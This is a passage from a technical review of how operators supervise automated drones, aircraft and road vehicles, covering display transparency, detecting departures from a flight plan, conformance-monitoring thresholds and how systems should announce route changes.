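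Spotting a reading outside its range and spotting a drone off its route both require the operator to compare what is happening with what should be happening, although the tasks differ. The experiment was also easier than real supervision, because each trial lasted less than nine minutes and the automation made no errors. Participants answered more questions about the flight correctly with the enhanced version (95 per cent, compared with 82 for the poorest), but one question was about how many "Delete" options a menu contained, so the scores partly measured knowledge of the interface.

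NASA's evidence is mainly opinion. Brandt and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitor up to 30 aircraft, once with the new displays and once without. The new displays included the table of factors and weights, and electronic checklists that divided the work between operator and automation. All six participants preferred these displays and rated them very highly for providing the awareness the task required. They were also more confident in the diversions they chose (7.8 compared with 6.3 on a nine-point scale). These ratings are a good reason to develop the displays further, but they do not show that the operators knew more. In Sulistyawati's study, pilots were most confident, relative to their accuracy, on the questions they answered worst.

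### The case against showing everything

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct drones that fly alongside them. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, however complex the systems behind them. He compared this to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

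Every extra item takes time to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency, but the results vary. Mercado's participants reported no increase, while Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty made operators slower and increased their workload, though it also improved their performance. An extra item may also bring no clear benefit. In Bass and colleagues' study of automated air traffic control, colours and symbols that showed environmental uncertainty were useful, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

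More detail can even make operators check less. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people who guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with the help of an agent called RoboLeader. The agent recommended route changes with no reason, with a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or with the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

When participants knew little about the proposed route, the agent's reason alone made them less complacent and helped them choose better routes. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit, and they did about as badly as people who had seen no reason. The added "1 hour" could mean either that the report was an hour old or that the fog was an hour away. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons gave no general benefit. People who had rated themselves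 as prone to complacency did worse than the others when the agent gave reasons.

A busy operator may also have good reason not to read the details. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, note that people may check automated advice less to manage their workload. If so, they will skip the extra information when they have the least attention to spare. Reminders may not solve this. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, telling participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

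A designer can try to direct the operator's attention instead of adding information. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, start from the view that a pilot must divide attention between monitoring the autopilot and other necessary work. On this view, the pilot needs enough awareness of the autopilot to keep the flight safe, but complete awareness would leave too little attention for the rest of the mission.

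Smith and Schnell had pilots carry out combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to control the aircraft. They measured the pilots' gaze, workload, trust and task performance. Performance and trust increased and workload fell when a system helped the pilots calibrate their attention. This supports the idea that pilots do not need to monitor the autopilot constantly. But a pilot could do better at other tasks by watching the autopilot less, so these gains do not show that the pilot would notice its mistakes. Greater trust is an improvement only if the autopilot is reliable enough to justify it.

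### Fitting the detail to the situation

At the German Aerospace Center, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, propose a display that shows more detail when the pilot needs it. Their pilot flies a fighter and manages several drones, with a computer that proposes mission plans. To decide what to show, they worked with military pilots to build an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system at several levels from its overall purpose down to its physical parts:

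1. the expected success rate of the mission;
2. how well the plan meets the mission objectives, and how much risk it carries;
3. tasking, timing and use of resources, and the risks to the pilot's aircraft, the drones and friendly forces, as well as the risk of a mishap;
4. physical functions, such as flight performance;
5. physical elements, such as the state of the engine and hydraulics.

An operator can move down the hierarchy to find the cause of a problem and back up to see why it matters. The display always shows the top three levels, the first two as bars and the third as icons. An icon is light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot clicks an icon to see details from the lower levels. The timing icon, for example, opens a timeline of every drone's tasks.

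This design is a compromise between two older approaches. Ecological interface design, in the form Ernst and colleagues describe, always shows every level. A "dark" display shows only what is abnormal.

The layout changes when the pilot has to choose a new plan. In one example, the drones are about to attack an airfield when an air-defence missile system appears near the runway. The expected success rate of the current plan falls, and the computer proposes two others. The display shows all the plans side by side, using the same bars and icons for each. The pilot can also show two plans on the map in different colours to see which drone would go to which target, and can compare the two plans' timelines.

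Airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states with earlier displays of this type. Fighter pilots helped develop the mission-plan version but had not evaluated it when Ernst and colleagues published their paper. The display's percentages may be hard to interpret. In one example, a plan meets 60 per cent of its objectives, carries 80 per cent risk and has an expected success rate of 40 per cent, but a pilot cannot tell from the display how the first two figures produce the third.

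Grey icons are also only as reliable as the computer's assessment, so a bad plan may look normal. The bars and icons summarise how well the plan is going but don't show the next action. The pilot needs the map or the timeline to see that, so a designer who borrows this method should give the next action a permanent place.

Hiding the lower levels until the pilot opens them reduces clutter, but it may not improve decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information to see used automation no more accurately than people with a fixed display.

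### A worked example: one delivery flight

Suppose the parcel drone flies to Mill Lane, descends to 10 metres above a garden and lowers the parcel on a line. It may change its own route unless the operator vetoes the change within 20 seconds. The table gives one reasonable choice of what to show, with invented figures.

| | Cruise | Approach | After a replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Left turn in 40 seconds" | "Stop at 10 metres, then lower parcel" | "Right turn in 45 seconds unless vetoed" |
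| Path | Current leg and the next two | Planned and actual height | Current path solid, proposed path dashed |
| Timing | Minutes early or late | Seconds to the next step | Time left to veto, new arrival time |
| Limits | Corridor, height band and battery reserve | Lowest height, edge of the garden | Any limit that the new route comes close to |
| Reasons | On request | Hidden | "Helicopter zone closed at 14:02" |
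| Uncertainty | Hidden unless it reaches a limit | Possible position error over the garden | Range of battery levels on landing |
| Alternatives | Hidden | Hidden | The next-best route |
| Contingency | "Link lost: hold 2 minutes, land at Riverside" | "Person below: climb to 30 metres and wait" | New lost-link plan, marked as changed |

During cruise, the main danger is that the operator stops looking, or looks but has nothing to compare the readings with. The display therefore keeps the limits beside the actual values, as in Kaber's better versions. The lost-link plan stays on the screen because it may change between legs and the operator will need it when the drone can no longer send anything.

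On approach, the operator may have only a few seconds to act, which is too little time to read an explanation. Knowing the rule for an automatic abort is more urgent. The Watchkeeper crew did not realise that their aircraft was already aborting. The parcel drone's operator should therefore read before the approach that the drone will climb suddenly if someone walks underneath.

After a replan, the operator has a proposal to judge, so the experiments on accepting and rejecting plans apply most directly. The display now gives the reason, the forecast and an alternative. It states when the helicopter zone closed, because "10 minutes" alone could be as confusing as RoboLeader's "1 hour". To judge the consequences of refusing the new route, the operator also needs to see what a veto will do, for example "Veto: hold at waypoint 5, battery for 6 minutes".

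Once the operator accepts the route or the 20 seconds run out, the display returns to its cruise layout and shows the new path as a solid line. The lost-link plan stays marked as changed until the operator acknowledges it, because an operator concentrating on the turn may have missed that the drone would now land somewhere else if it lost its link.

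## Detecting a departure from the plan

An operator can have the plan on the display and still not notice when the system stops following it. Someone who knows more of the route will probably notice sooner. A direct test would teach some operators the whole route and others only part of it, make an aircraft leave the route without warning, and time how long each group took to notice and take over. A brief search found no such experiment with uncrewed aircraft, although one may exist. The closest match was an experiment with cars.

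### Drivers who could see the planned path

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car and had the automation fail silently, missing a hazard without giving a warning. Each driver had one of four windscreen displays: nothing extra, boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both the boxes and the line.

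During a failure, the clue on the display was either that the pedestrian had no box or that the green line ran straight through the pedestrian. Every driver met six failures and had about ten seconds in each from the first visible sign of the hazard to the collision. Half of the drivers drove by day and half at night.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that Wang and colleagues summarise, or about 85 per cent. The display made no statistically significant difference to this rate. Road conditions had a much clearer effect, with drivers taking over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

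Wang and colleagues also estimated each display's indirect effect on takeovers through drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness. This effect is the product of how much the display raised the ratings and how strongly higher ratings went with successful takeovers. It was positive and significant for all three displays. For the planned path, however, a direct effect of −0.34, which covers everything except awareness, cancelled out the indirect effect of 0.33. The direct effect is very uncertain (95 per cent interval −1.00 to 0.31), but the sum of the two is no evidence that seeing the path helped drivers take over.

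The indirect effect is also open to doubt, because drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably report having been well aware, so success may have raised the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. However, they tested each display with only 12 drivers and put their chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays at 43 per cent, so the displays may have helped even though the experiment didn't show it.

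More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more than those with no display. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91, and they were 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with the path and boxes. The extra trust was misplaced, because the car was about to hit something in each of these events.

The experiment also did not test whether drivers notice a departure from the plan, because the car never departed from it. The car followed the green line into the pedestrian, so the driver had to recognise a bad plan by comparing it with the road. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses a similar failure, in which a car overtakes on a path that crosses that of a motorcyclist it has not detected. By contrast, when an aircraft takes a wrong turn over open country, nothing in its surroundings looks wrong, and only someone who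 knows the route can tell. Neither car experiment tests whether operators can detect this kind of error.

### What drone pilots say they notice

Grindley and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots about how they had come to intervene in automated flight. The pilots flew medium or large fixed-wing drones beyond visual line of sight and had an average of 527 hours on such aircraft. Five served in the Royal Air Force and four worked for commercial operators. Each described two events that had not ended in a crash, one in which the pilot had decided to intervene and one in which the system had intervened or had indicated that the crew needed to.

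The second group were all failures, including four of air-data sensors, one of an engine and one of a communications link. The pilots' own interventions were more varied. Three pilots avoided bad weather, one avoided other aircraft, two corrected an input error, and three dealt with a fault that the system had not yet reported.

The interviewers used the Schema World Action Research Method, which sorts what people say about a decision into what they knew and expected (schema), the information and conditions around them (world), and what they did (action). They added questions about trust. The lead researcher coded all the transcripts, and a second researcher independently coded about a tenth of the passages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

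κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.51, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which researchers usually call moderate. That level is understandable with so many codes to choose from, but another coder might have produced somewhat different counts.

Pilots referred most often to display indications (215 times), because the display was often their only current source of information about the aircraft. They often learnt of a problem from a warning, and faults that stayed below the warning threshold were harder to find. Sometimes they noticed a problem because a number changed or failed to change when it should have.

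The status of the aircraft came next, with 197 references. This category includes cases where pilots were alerted to a change because the aircraft didn't behave as expected, such as descending when it should have stayed level. These reports are the best direct evidence that knowing the plan helps drone pilots notice trouble.

The third most frequent factor was technological conditions (131), meaning how the equipment produced and presented information. Pilots complained of old data that looked current and readings whose safe range they had to remember. The fourth was system monitoring (107). A pilot who looked away and forgot the earlier reading could miss a wrongly set altitude. Pilots said they got used to how the screen normally looked and then spotted changes in the pattern. They found constant monitoring tiring.

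As an example of automation surprise, one pilot said that automatic speed and height holds could appear to do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, and that "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". When pilots spoke of distrusting the aircraft, they most often mentioned not knowing enough about how the system worked.

The interviews show that pilots notice departures in this way, but they cannot show how often or how quickly. Only three of the eighteen events involved a fault that the pilot dealt with before the system reported it, and in another four the problem was weather or other aircraft. Pilots can't recall a departure they never noticed, and the researchers excluded events that ended in a crash, so the sample leaves out the worst failures of detection. The pilots also knew by the interview what had been wrong, which can make an early clue seem more obvious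 than it was. The number of references partly reflects what the interviewers asked about. More than half of the interviews were with Royal Air Force Reaper crews, so the results may not apply to someone supervising small delivery drones.

### Sounds, controls and hidden faults

Pilots who had stood near the aircraft or flown crewed ones told Grindley and colleagues that hearing the engine helped. This suggests giving remote operators sound as well as a display. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the idea in an experiment by Kevin Williams, which Darby (2012) summarises in *Sensational Development*. Thirty-two people flew a simulated drone along a set route for about 40 minutes while dealing with system failures. Half had been in command of a crewed aircraft, and none had controlled a drone. The experiment compared a purely visual control station with one that also used sound,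 and manual control with a more automated mode.

With sound, participants responded better to engine failures but not to failures of heading control. Both failures had an audible warning, but participants could also hear the engine itself. Williams could not tell whether this explained the difference.

The heading failures are more like a departure from plan, because the aircraft drifted off its commanded heading before any warning appeared. A significant proportion of the pilots corrected the drift before the warning, but only when they had no sound. None of the participants without flying experience did so, with or without sound. Yet some people in both groups had clearly seen the drift, because they moved the cursor over the recovery button and then waited for the warning.

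These participants knew the plan and saw that the aircraft was departing from it, but they waited for the alarm before responding. That was sensible enough in a simulator, where the warning always came and a delay did little harm. An operator who forms the same habit in real flight loses some of the time available to intervene on every departure, and all of it if the warning fails. Researchers who time only the button press will also conclude that people notice departures later than they actually do.

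The pilots may have been the only ones to act early because they had experience of crewed flight, or because people who become pilots differ in temperament from others. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) have since investigated whether such experience affects how much operators trust uncrewed aircraft.

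Sometimes an autopilot hides a fault by correcting for it. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 airline pilots flew a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aeroplane and called out anything that seemed wrong. In one scenario, an engine lost its power over 60 seconds. In another, ice built up and made the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. Each pilot faced the two problems both when flying by hand and when using the autopilot.

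The pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds, whether on autopilot or flying by hand. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 first saw it in the manifold pressure, an engine reading that began to fall immediately. No reading clearly indicated icing. The pilots took an average of 78 seconds to notice it on autopilot and 70 by hand, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Eight pilots on autopilot noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, as did two flying by hand, apparently because they had been correcting the rising nose without realising it.

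When the autopilot was on, pilots could detect the problem from the control column, which moved further and further forward as the autopilot made larger corrections for the ice. Eleven of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column noticed the problem before the stall, compared with one of the seven whose hands were off it. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more alert ones may have been more likely to hold it, but the difference is large.

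Bainbridge warned about this kind of hidden failure. An operator on the ground usually has no control column that moves with the autopilot, so the display has to show how much the autopilot is correcting. For instance, it could show how much of the available elevator movement the autopilot is using, next to the normal amount for that part of the flight.

### How conformance monitoring works

Conformance monitoring takes five steps, which a computer can repeat several times a second for hours without tiring.

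The monitor starts by working out the planned state, which is where the drone should be at this moment. Suppose a straight leg begins at point A at time t₀, and the drone should fly it at speed v in the direction of the unit vector u (an arrow of length one that points along the leg). Its planned position at time t is

p(t) = A + v(t − t₀)u.

The monitor then takes the measured state, m(t), usually from satellite navigation. The deviation is the difference between the two:

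d(t) = m(t) − p(t).

Splitting the deviation into parts helps because the parts have different causes and limits. If n is a unit vector perpendicular to the leg, the sideways deviation is d · n and the deviation along the route is d · u. Dividing the deviation along the route by v gives how many seconds early or late the drone is. The monitor compares height separately.

Next the monitor compares each part with a threshold T. For the sideways part, it registers a departure if

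|d · n| > T.

Finally, a persistence rule sets how long the deviation must stay above the threshold before the operator gets an alert. This prevents one bad position reading from triggering an alert.

Tom Reynolds and John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed conformance monitoring for air traffic control, where controllers have to notice when an aircraft isn't following its clearance. They treated this as a fault detection problem. A model predicts how a complying aircraft would behave, and the monitor gives an alert when the observed behaviour differs from the prediction by more than a normal amount. The model has to account for normal behaviour such as the curve of a turn, because a model with only straight lines between waypoints would cause an alert at every corner.

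Reynolds and Hansman also considered what a monitor should measure. A monitor that tracks only position detects a departure late, because an aircraft has to bank, turn, and then fly for some time before it is far from its route. If the monitor also receives heading or bank angle, it can detect the turn as it begins.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. A delivery drone flies at 30 metres per second in still air, in the middle of a corridor that extends 150 metres to each side. A fault turns it 10 degrees off course. It then drifts sideways at

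30 × sin 10° = 5.2 metres per second.

The monitor gives an alert at 60 metres, which the drone reaches after 11.5 seconds. The drone reaches the edge of the corridor after 28.8 seconds, so the operator has 17.3 seconds to understand the alert, decide and act.

An earlier alert would give the operator more time, but position readings contain errors. Suppose these follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation, σ, of 15 metres. The 60-metre threshold is then 4σ. The monitor checks the position every second, but the error changes slowly, so only about one check in ten is independent of those before it. This makes 360 independent checks an hour. While the drone is exactly on its route, the expected number of false alerts per hour is

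360 × P(|Z| > k),

where k is the threshold in standard deviations and P(|Z| > k) is the chance that a normally distributed error is larger than that. For 3σ this chance is 0.0027, which gives about one false alert an hour. For 4σ it is 0.000063, or about one in 44 hours.

| Alert rule | Alert after | Time left before the edge | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 45 metres (3σ) | 8.6 seconds | 20.2 seconds | About one an hour |
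| Beyond 60 metres (4σ) | 11.5 seconds | 17.3 seconds | About one in 44 hours |
| Beyond 75 metres (5σ) | 14.4 seconds | 14.4 seconds | About one in 4,800 hours |
| Beyond 45 metres twice, 10 seconds apart | 18.6 seconds | 10.2 seconds | About one in 380 hours |

Raising the alert threshold from 3σ to 4σ delays detection by 2.9 seconds but removes almost all of the false alerts, so it is clearly worth doing here. It matters even more to an operator supervising 20 drones, who would get a false alert about every three minutes at 3σ.

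The 5σ threshold gives an earlier alert and fewer false ones than the persistence rule in the last row, but only if position errors follow a normal distribution, and real errors don't follow it closely. A signal that bounces off a building can briefly shift the reading by far more than 75 metres, and then only the persistence rule prevents a false alert. The figure of 4,800 hours is therefore much less believable than the figure of 44. A rule that requires two or three seconds above the threshold would filter out the briefest jumps and delay the alert less than the ten-second rule does.

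The alert times are also rough averages. An error of one standard deviation at the wrong moment makes the alert 2.9 seconds earlier or later. A monitor that checked only once every ten seconds could register the 60-metre point almost ten seconds late, leaving the operator as little as 7.3 seconds.

A designer can set the alert threshold by working backwards from the time the operator needs. If the operator needs 20 seconds, the alert must come by the time the drone is 46 metres off its route, which means roughly a 3σ threshold and a false alert every hour. If that is too many false alerts, the designer has to change something other than the threshold, such as by using better positioning, a wider corridor or a slower drone. With better positioning (σ of 5 metres), a 4σ threshold is 20 metres, and the operator gets 25 seconds.

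Monitoring direction as well as position would detect this fault almost at once. The monitor should compare the direction of the leg with the drone's direction of travel, rather than with the direction its nose is pointing. In a crosswind of 5.2 metres per second, the drone has to point 10 degrees into the wind to stay on its route, so a monitor that checked the nose would give a false alert.

### Checking where the system is about to go

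Some autonomous systems calculate their path several seconds ahead, so a monitor can check the path before the vehicle follows it. *AURA* (2026) describes such a check for a robot that travels through city streets with occasional human help. The system projects the robot's predicted path onto the image from its front camera and marks everything the robot can't cross, such as walls. If more than 10 per cent of the path overlaps these areas, the system flags that a human needs to take over.

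A second check tests whether the robot is following the person's instructions. A model that interprets images compares a picture of the robot's predicted path with a picture of the correct path to judge whether the robot is going where the person wanted. This check can catch a robot that takes a wrong turn or stands still when it should move. But a robot on a new street has no record of the correct path, so a working system would have to compare the predicted path with the instruction itself, which is harder.

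Comparing the robot's predicted path with the walls can reveal a bad plan, which ordinary conformance monitoring can't do, and comparing it with the instruction can reveal a departure. Both checks assume that the robot will follow its predicted path. It may not if a motor fails, so a designer still needs to compare its measured position with the plan.

Any monitor also needs a list of the departures the system is allowed to make. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published by War on the Rocks, a test pilot who has flown with autonomous combat aircraft writes that their behaviour can be both correct and unexpected. If the parcel drone is allowed to climb to avoid a person underneath it, the monitor needs that rule and its trigger as well as the planned height. It can then distinguish a climb over a person, which the rule allows, from a climb with nobody below.

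### How the comparison fails

A frozen position reading can hide a departure from a monitor as well as from an operator. If the position feed freezes while the drone is on its route, a monitor that checks only sideways deviation will never give an alert. If the monitor also checks timing, the drone will appear to fall another 30 metres behind every second, and a 60-metre threshold will trigger an alert after two seconds. That alert is misleading, because it suggests the drone has stopped. The monitor should check when the drone sent each position, and the display should show "No current position" when the latest one is too old. Grindley and colleagues recommend that systems detect and report stale data in this way.

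The plan in the monitor can be out of date too. Suppose the drone accepts a new route around a closed helicopter zone, but the monitor keeps the old one. When the drone turns away from the zone as planned, the operator gets an alert and may send it back to the old route. If the new route reaches neither the drone nor the monitor, the drone flies the old route into the zone and the monitor detects no deviation, while the operator believes the drone has accepted the change. Giving every plan a version number, and having the drone report which version it is flying, would let the monitor catch both errors.

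After months of reliable alerts, operators may also stop looking for drift themselves. The FAA participants who waited with the cursor over the button had at least seen the drift. Relying on the monitor is reasonable for the things it measures well, since people are poor at this kind of watching, but it is dangerous for everything else. A monitor that compared only position and height with the plan would have missed the ice in the Delft simulator until the aircraft began to stall. Operators therefore need a short list of what the monitor does not check, so that they can focus on those things.

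False position data is harder to deal with because it is current and agrees with the plan. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals. Suppose these place the drone 100 metres left of its true position. The autopilot steers right until the false position is back on the route, and the drone ends up 100 metres right of the route. If the attacker shifts the false position slowly, the monitor measures only small deviations. A pilot whose aircraft had a sensor failure described the same difficulty to Grindley and colleagues: "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?"

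The operator then needs evidence that does not come from GPS, such as the view from the drone's camera, to compare with the drone's reported position on the map. In an experiment on this method, 36 participants supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. At set times, an attack turned a drone at least 30 degrees off its heading, and 10 to 20 seconds later the participant received a message about a possible attack. Almost half of all the messages participants received were false alarms, and they compared the camera view with the map to tell which attacks were real.

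Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms after only a tutorial and a practice session. The number of drones made no significant difference. Participants who took longer to decide were wrong more often, perhaps because they were struggling to match the picture to the map. Overall, participants succeeded most often when they used distinctive road patterns (86 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for coastlines and special buildings).

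The message told them which drone to check and when, so the experiment does not show that they would have noticed an attack unaided. Operators who wait for a message will miss any attack the automatic detector misses. They could instead make the comparison at fixed points in every flight. A planner can prepare for this by choosing a few distinctive road junctions along the route and listing when each should appear in the camera picture.

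## Making the system announce that it is leaving the plan

A monitor that compares position with the plan can detect a detour only after the drone has moved measurably off its route. The drone's planning software has the new route and the reason for it before the turn begins, so an announcement from the drone can reach the operator sooner and include the reason. The designer has to decide which departures the drone should announce, whether to announce them before or after they happen, whether to ask for consent, how to word the message, and whether the operator should see, hear or feel it.

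### Which departures to announce, and when

An aircraft should send the operator a message about any change that makes the operator's expectations wrong, for instance about the next turn, the arrival time, the landing site or what the aircraft will do if the link fails. The small corrections it constantly makes for wind need no message because they keep it on the plan.

Too many messages are also a problem, especially for an operator with several aircraft. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, describe a display that explains search drones' decisions. When they showed an early version to 26 students familiar with drones, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. They recommend prioritising uncertain decisions and those that could endanger the mission. A drone's decision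 to leave its search pattern and follow a possible victim would then take priority over another's decision to fly lower because of mist.

If there is time, the system should announce a departure from the plan before making it, while the operator can still object. A drone about to hit another aircraft has to act at once. It should announce the manoeuvre as it begins, because an operator who sees an unexplained climb may try to correct it.

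### Asking for consent or giving notice

Under management by consent, the system waits for the operator's approval, so it doesn't act if the operator doesn't answer. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action in time.

Requiring the operator's consent before the system acts protects only against errors that the operator notices. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation continue. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, and they missed this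 most often when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. When pilots can't predict this, their approval becomes a formality. A request for consent should therefore list everything the system will do. If a detour also lowers the cruising height, the operator needs to see both changes.

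Vetoes have a similar weakness. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, but displayed a box up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could veto the action. Operators using this version showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept automated decisions without checking them properly.

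The direct comparisons do not settle which arrangement is better. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlled up to four drones. Management by consent had clear advantages over manual control, but the results for management by exception were mixed. In one study, consent produced the best situation awareness and performance, while in the other there was no difference.

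A designer can decide whether the system should wait for consent or act unless vetoed by asking which would be worse if the operator is busy and doesn't reply. If a helicopter zone closes ahead of a delivery drone, staying on the old route is dangerous, so the drone should make the detour unless the operator vetoes it. If the software proposes leaving the parcel in a different garden, waiting only uses some battery, so it should ask for consent. The drone also needs a safe action for when no reply comes, such as taking the parcel back to the depot.

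### Wording the message

Suppose the parcel drone has to go round the helicopter zone. A poor message would be:

> "Caution: route amended due to airspace constraint."

This is accurate, but the operator can't tell from it whether the drone has already turned, where it is going or whether there is still time to object. "Caution" may also suggest a fault. A better message, sent at 14:03:25, would be:

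> "The route is changing because the helicopter zone ahead closed at 14:02. The vehicle will turn right at waypoint 5 at 14:04:10 and rejoin the route at waypoint 8. If you veto this by 14:03:45, it will hold at waypoint 5 instead."

The operator now knows what has changed, why, what comes next and the deadline for objecting. The operator can also recognise a fault if the drone turns left at waypoint 5 or is still flying straight at 14:04:30. Clock times help because the message may stay on the screen for a while, and "in 45 seconds" would soon be wrong unless the display counted down.

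The better message is still long for someone watching several drones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people correctly reported about four details on average, and advise limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information. They also put a short statement of the event and the drone's response beside its icon on the map, so that the operator would be less likely to attribute the message to the wrong drone. For the parcel drone, this label could read "Zone closed: right turn 14:04:10, veto by 14:03:45", with the rest in a side panel.

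### Sight, sound and touch

A written message helps only once the operator looks at it. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter on changes that cockpit automation made by itself. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator. When the automation changed its status, a third of them saw a visual signal, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third received both.

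Pilots with only the visual signal noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For most events, pilots who wore the vibrating device also responded about a second sooner. For one event they took about two seconds, compared with five for pilots with only the visual signal. Each group had only seven pilots, so these figures are rough.

The pilots sometimes missed a vibration when using the arm with the device on it. Sarter also warned that vibrations on a flight deck might mask the signal. This would be less of a problem in a ground station, so touch may suit remote operators better than it suited the pilots.

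An operator who is looking away can still hear an alert, but the sound needs to be distinctive, unlike the Predator B console's single tone for every fault. Sound and vibration are most useful for directing the operator to the screen, where text can explain the change. A designer could use one sound or vibration pattern for a notice and another for a message that needs an answer.

### When an expected alert does not appear

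The absence of an alert can also change behaviour. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 people acted as remote supervisors of automated road vehicles. Each person completed four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles. A separate paper on how many vehicles one person can supervise uses the same experiment.

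Each vehicle appeared as a recorded video with a coloured border, a text message and a timer showing how long it had been stationary. Participants had to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to another operator, who would in theory take over. Some stops needed no help, such as those at traffic lights or to let passengers out. Others, Bogg and Birrell's "call dilemmas", were meant to prompt an intervention. For example, a vehicle stayed put after the lights turned green or stopped for no stated reason. These dilemmas lasted 51 seconds on average.

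The border was green when a vehicle was moving and red when the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move again. The border normally turned amber after the vehicle had been at rest for 10 seconds. Bogg and Birrell meant amber to draw attention to a vehicle that might be stuck, but they also told participants that it meant the stop was probably temporary.

In each trial, the researchers withheld the amber alert during one vehicle's last event, although the vehicle stood still for much longer than 10 seconds. Half of these events were call dilemmas and half needed no help. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when help was needed (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

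Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel a strong urge to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the alert reduces this urge by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation. The other results fit this explanation. Participants intervened more during longer stops (r = 0.83), and more than half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and one said that after a long wait without an update, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction.

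Another possible explanation is that participants intervened because the vehicle appeared not to have detected that it had stopped, which would be a good reason to call for help. They had learnt from the key that a green border meant the vehicle was not stationary, so a border that stayed green contradicted both the video and the timer.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the alert from that of timing. The altered event always came at the end of a trial, when participants may have been more tired, practised or impatient. Each participant saw only four altered events, two of each type. Bogg and Birrell compared the stops that needed no help with others of similar length, but compared the altered call dilemmas with all the other call dilemmas, some of which may have been less obvious. A stronger test would show the same video with the alert to some participants and without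 it to others, at varying points in the trial.

The text message had the largest effect. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle requested help, and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. Many of the stops without a request were brief and harmless, so holding back was usually right. But the figures suggest that participants would often leave a stuck vehicle alone if it did not request help.

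Bogg and Birrell call the alert a "double-edged sword" because it prevented unnecessary interventions but also seems to have suppressed some that the vehicles needed. They recommend sending a confirming message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when that is uncertain. Sending the confirming message is sound if the vehicle has evidence for it, such as a door sensor showing that passengers are still boarding. Sending no message is doubtful advice, because silence could also mean that the link has failed or the software has crashed. A message such as "Stopped, cause unknown" would be clearer.

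### Agents that report changes of plan

To report a change of plan, software has to keep track of what it is trying to do. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) add such reporting to programs built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the facts the program currently holds, desires are the results it should bring about, and intentions are the tasks it is carrying out. The program also has a library of plans, each with the conditions under which it applies.

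In the original version of the programming language, a task disappeared when the program could take no further steps on it, whether it had succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues keep the task and label it pending, active, successful or failed. They also add attention rules of the form

ψ ⇝ ⟨e, I⟩.

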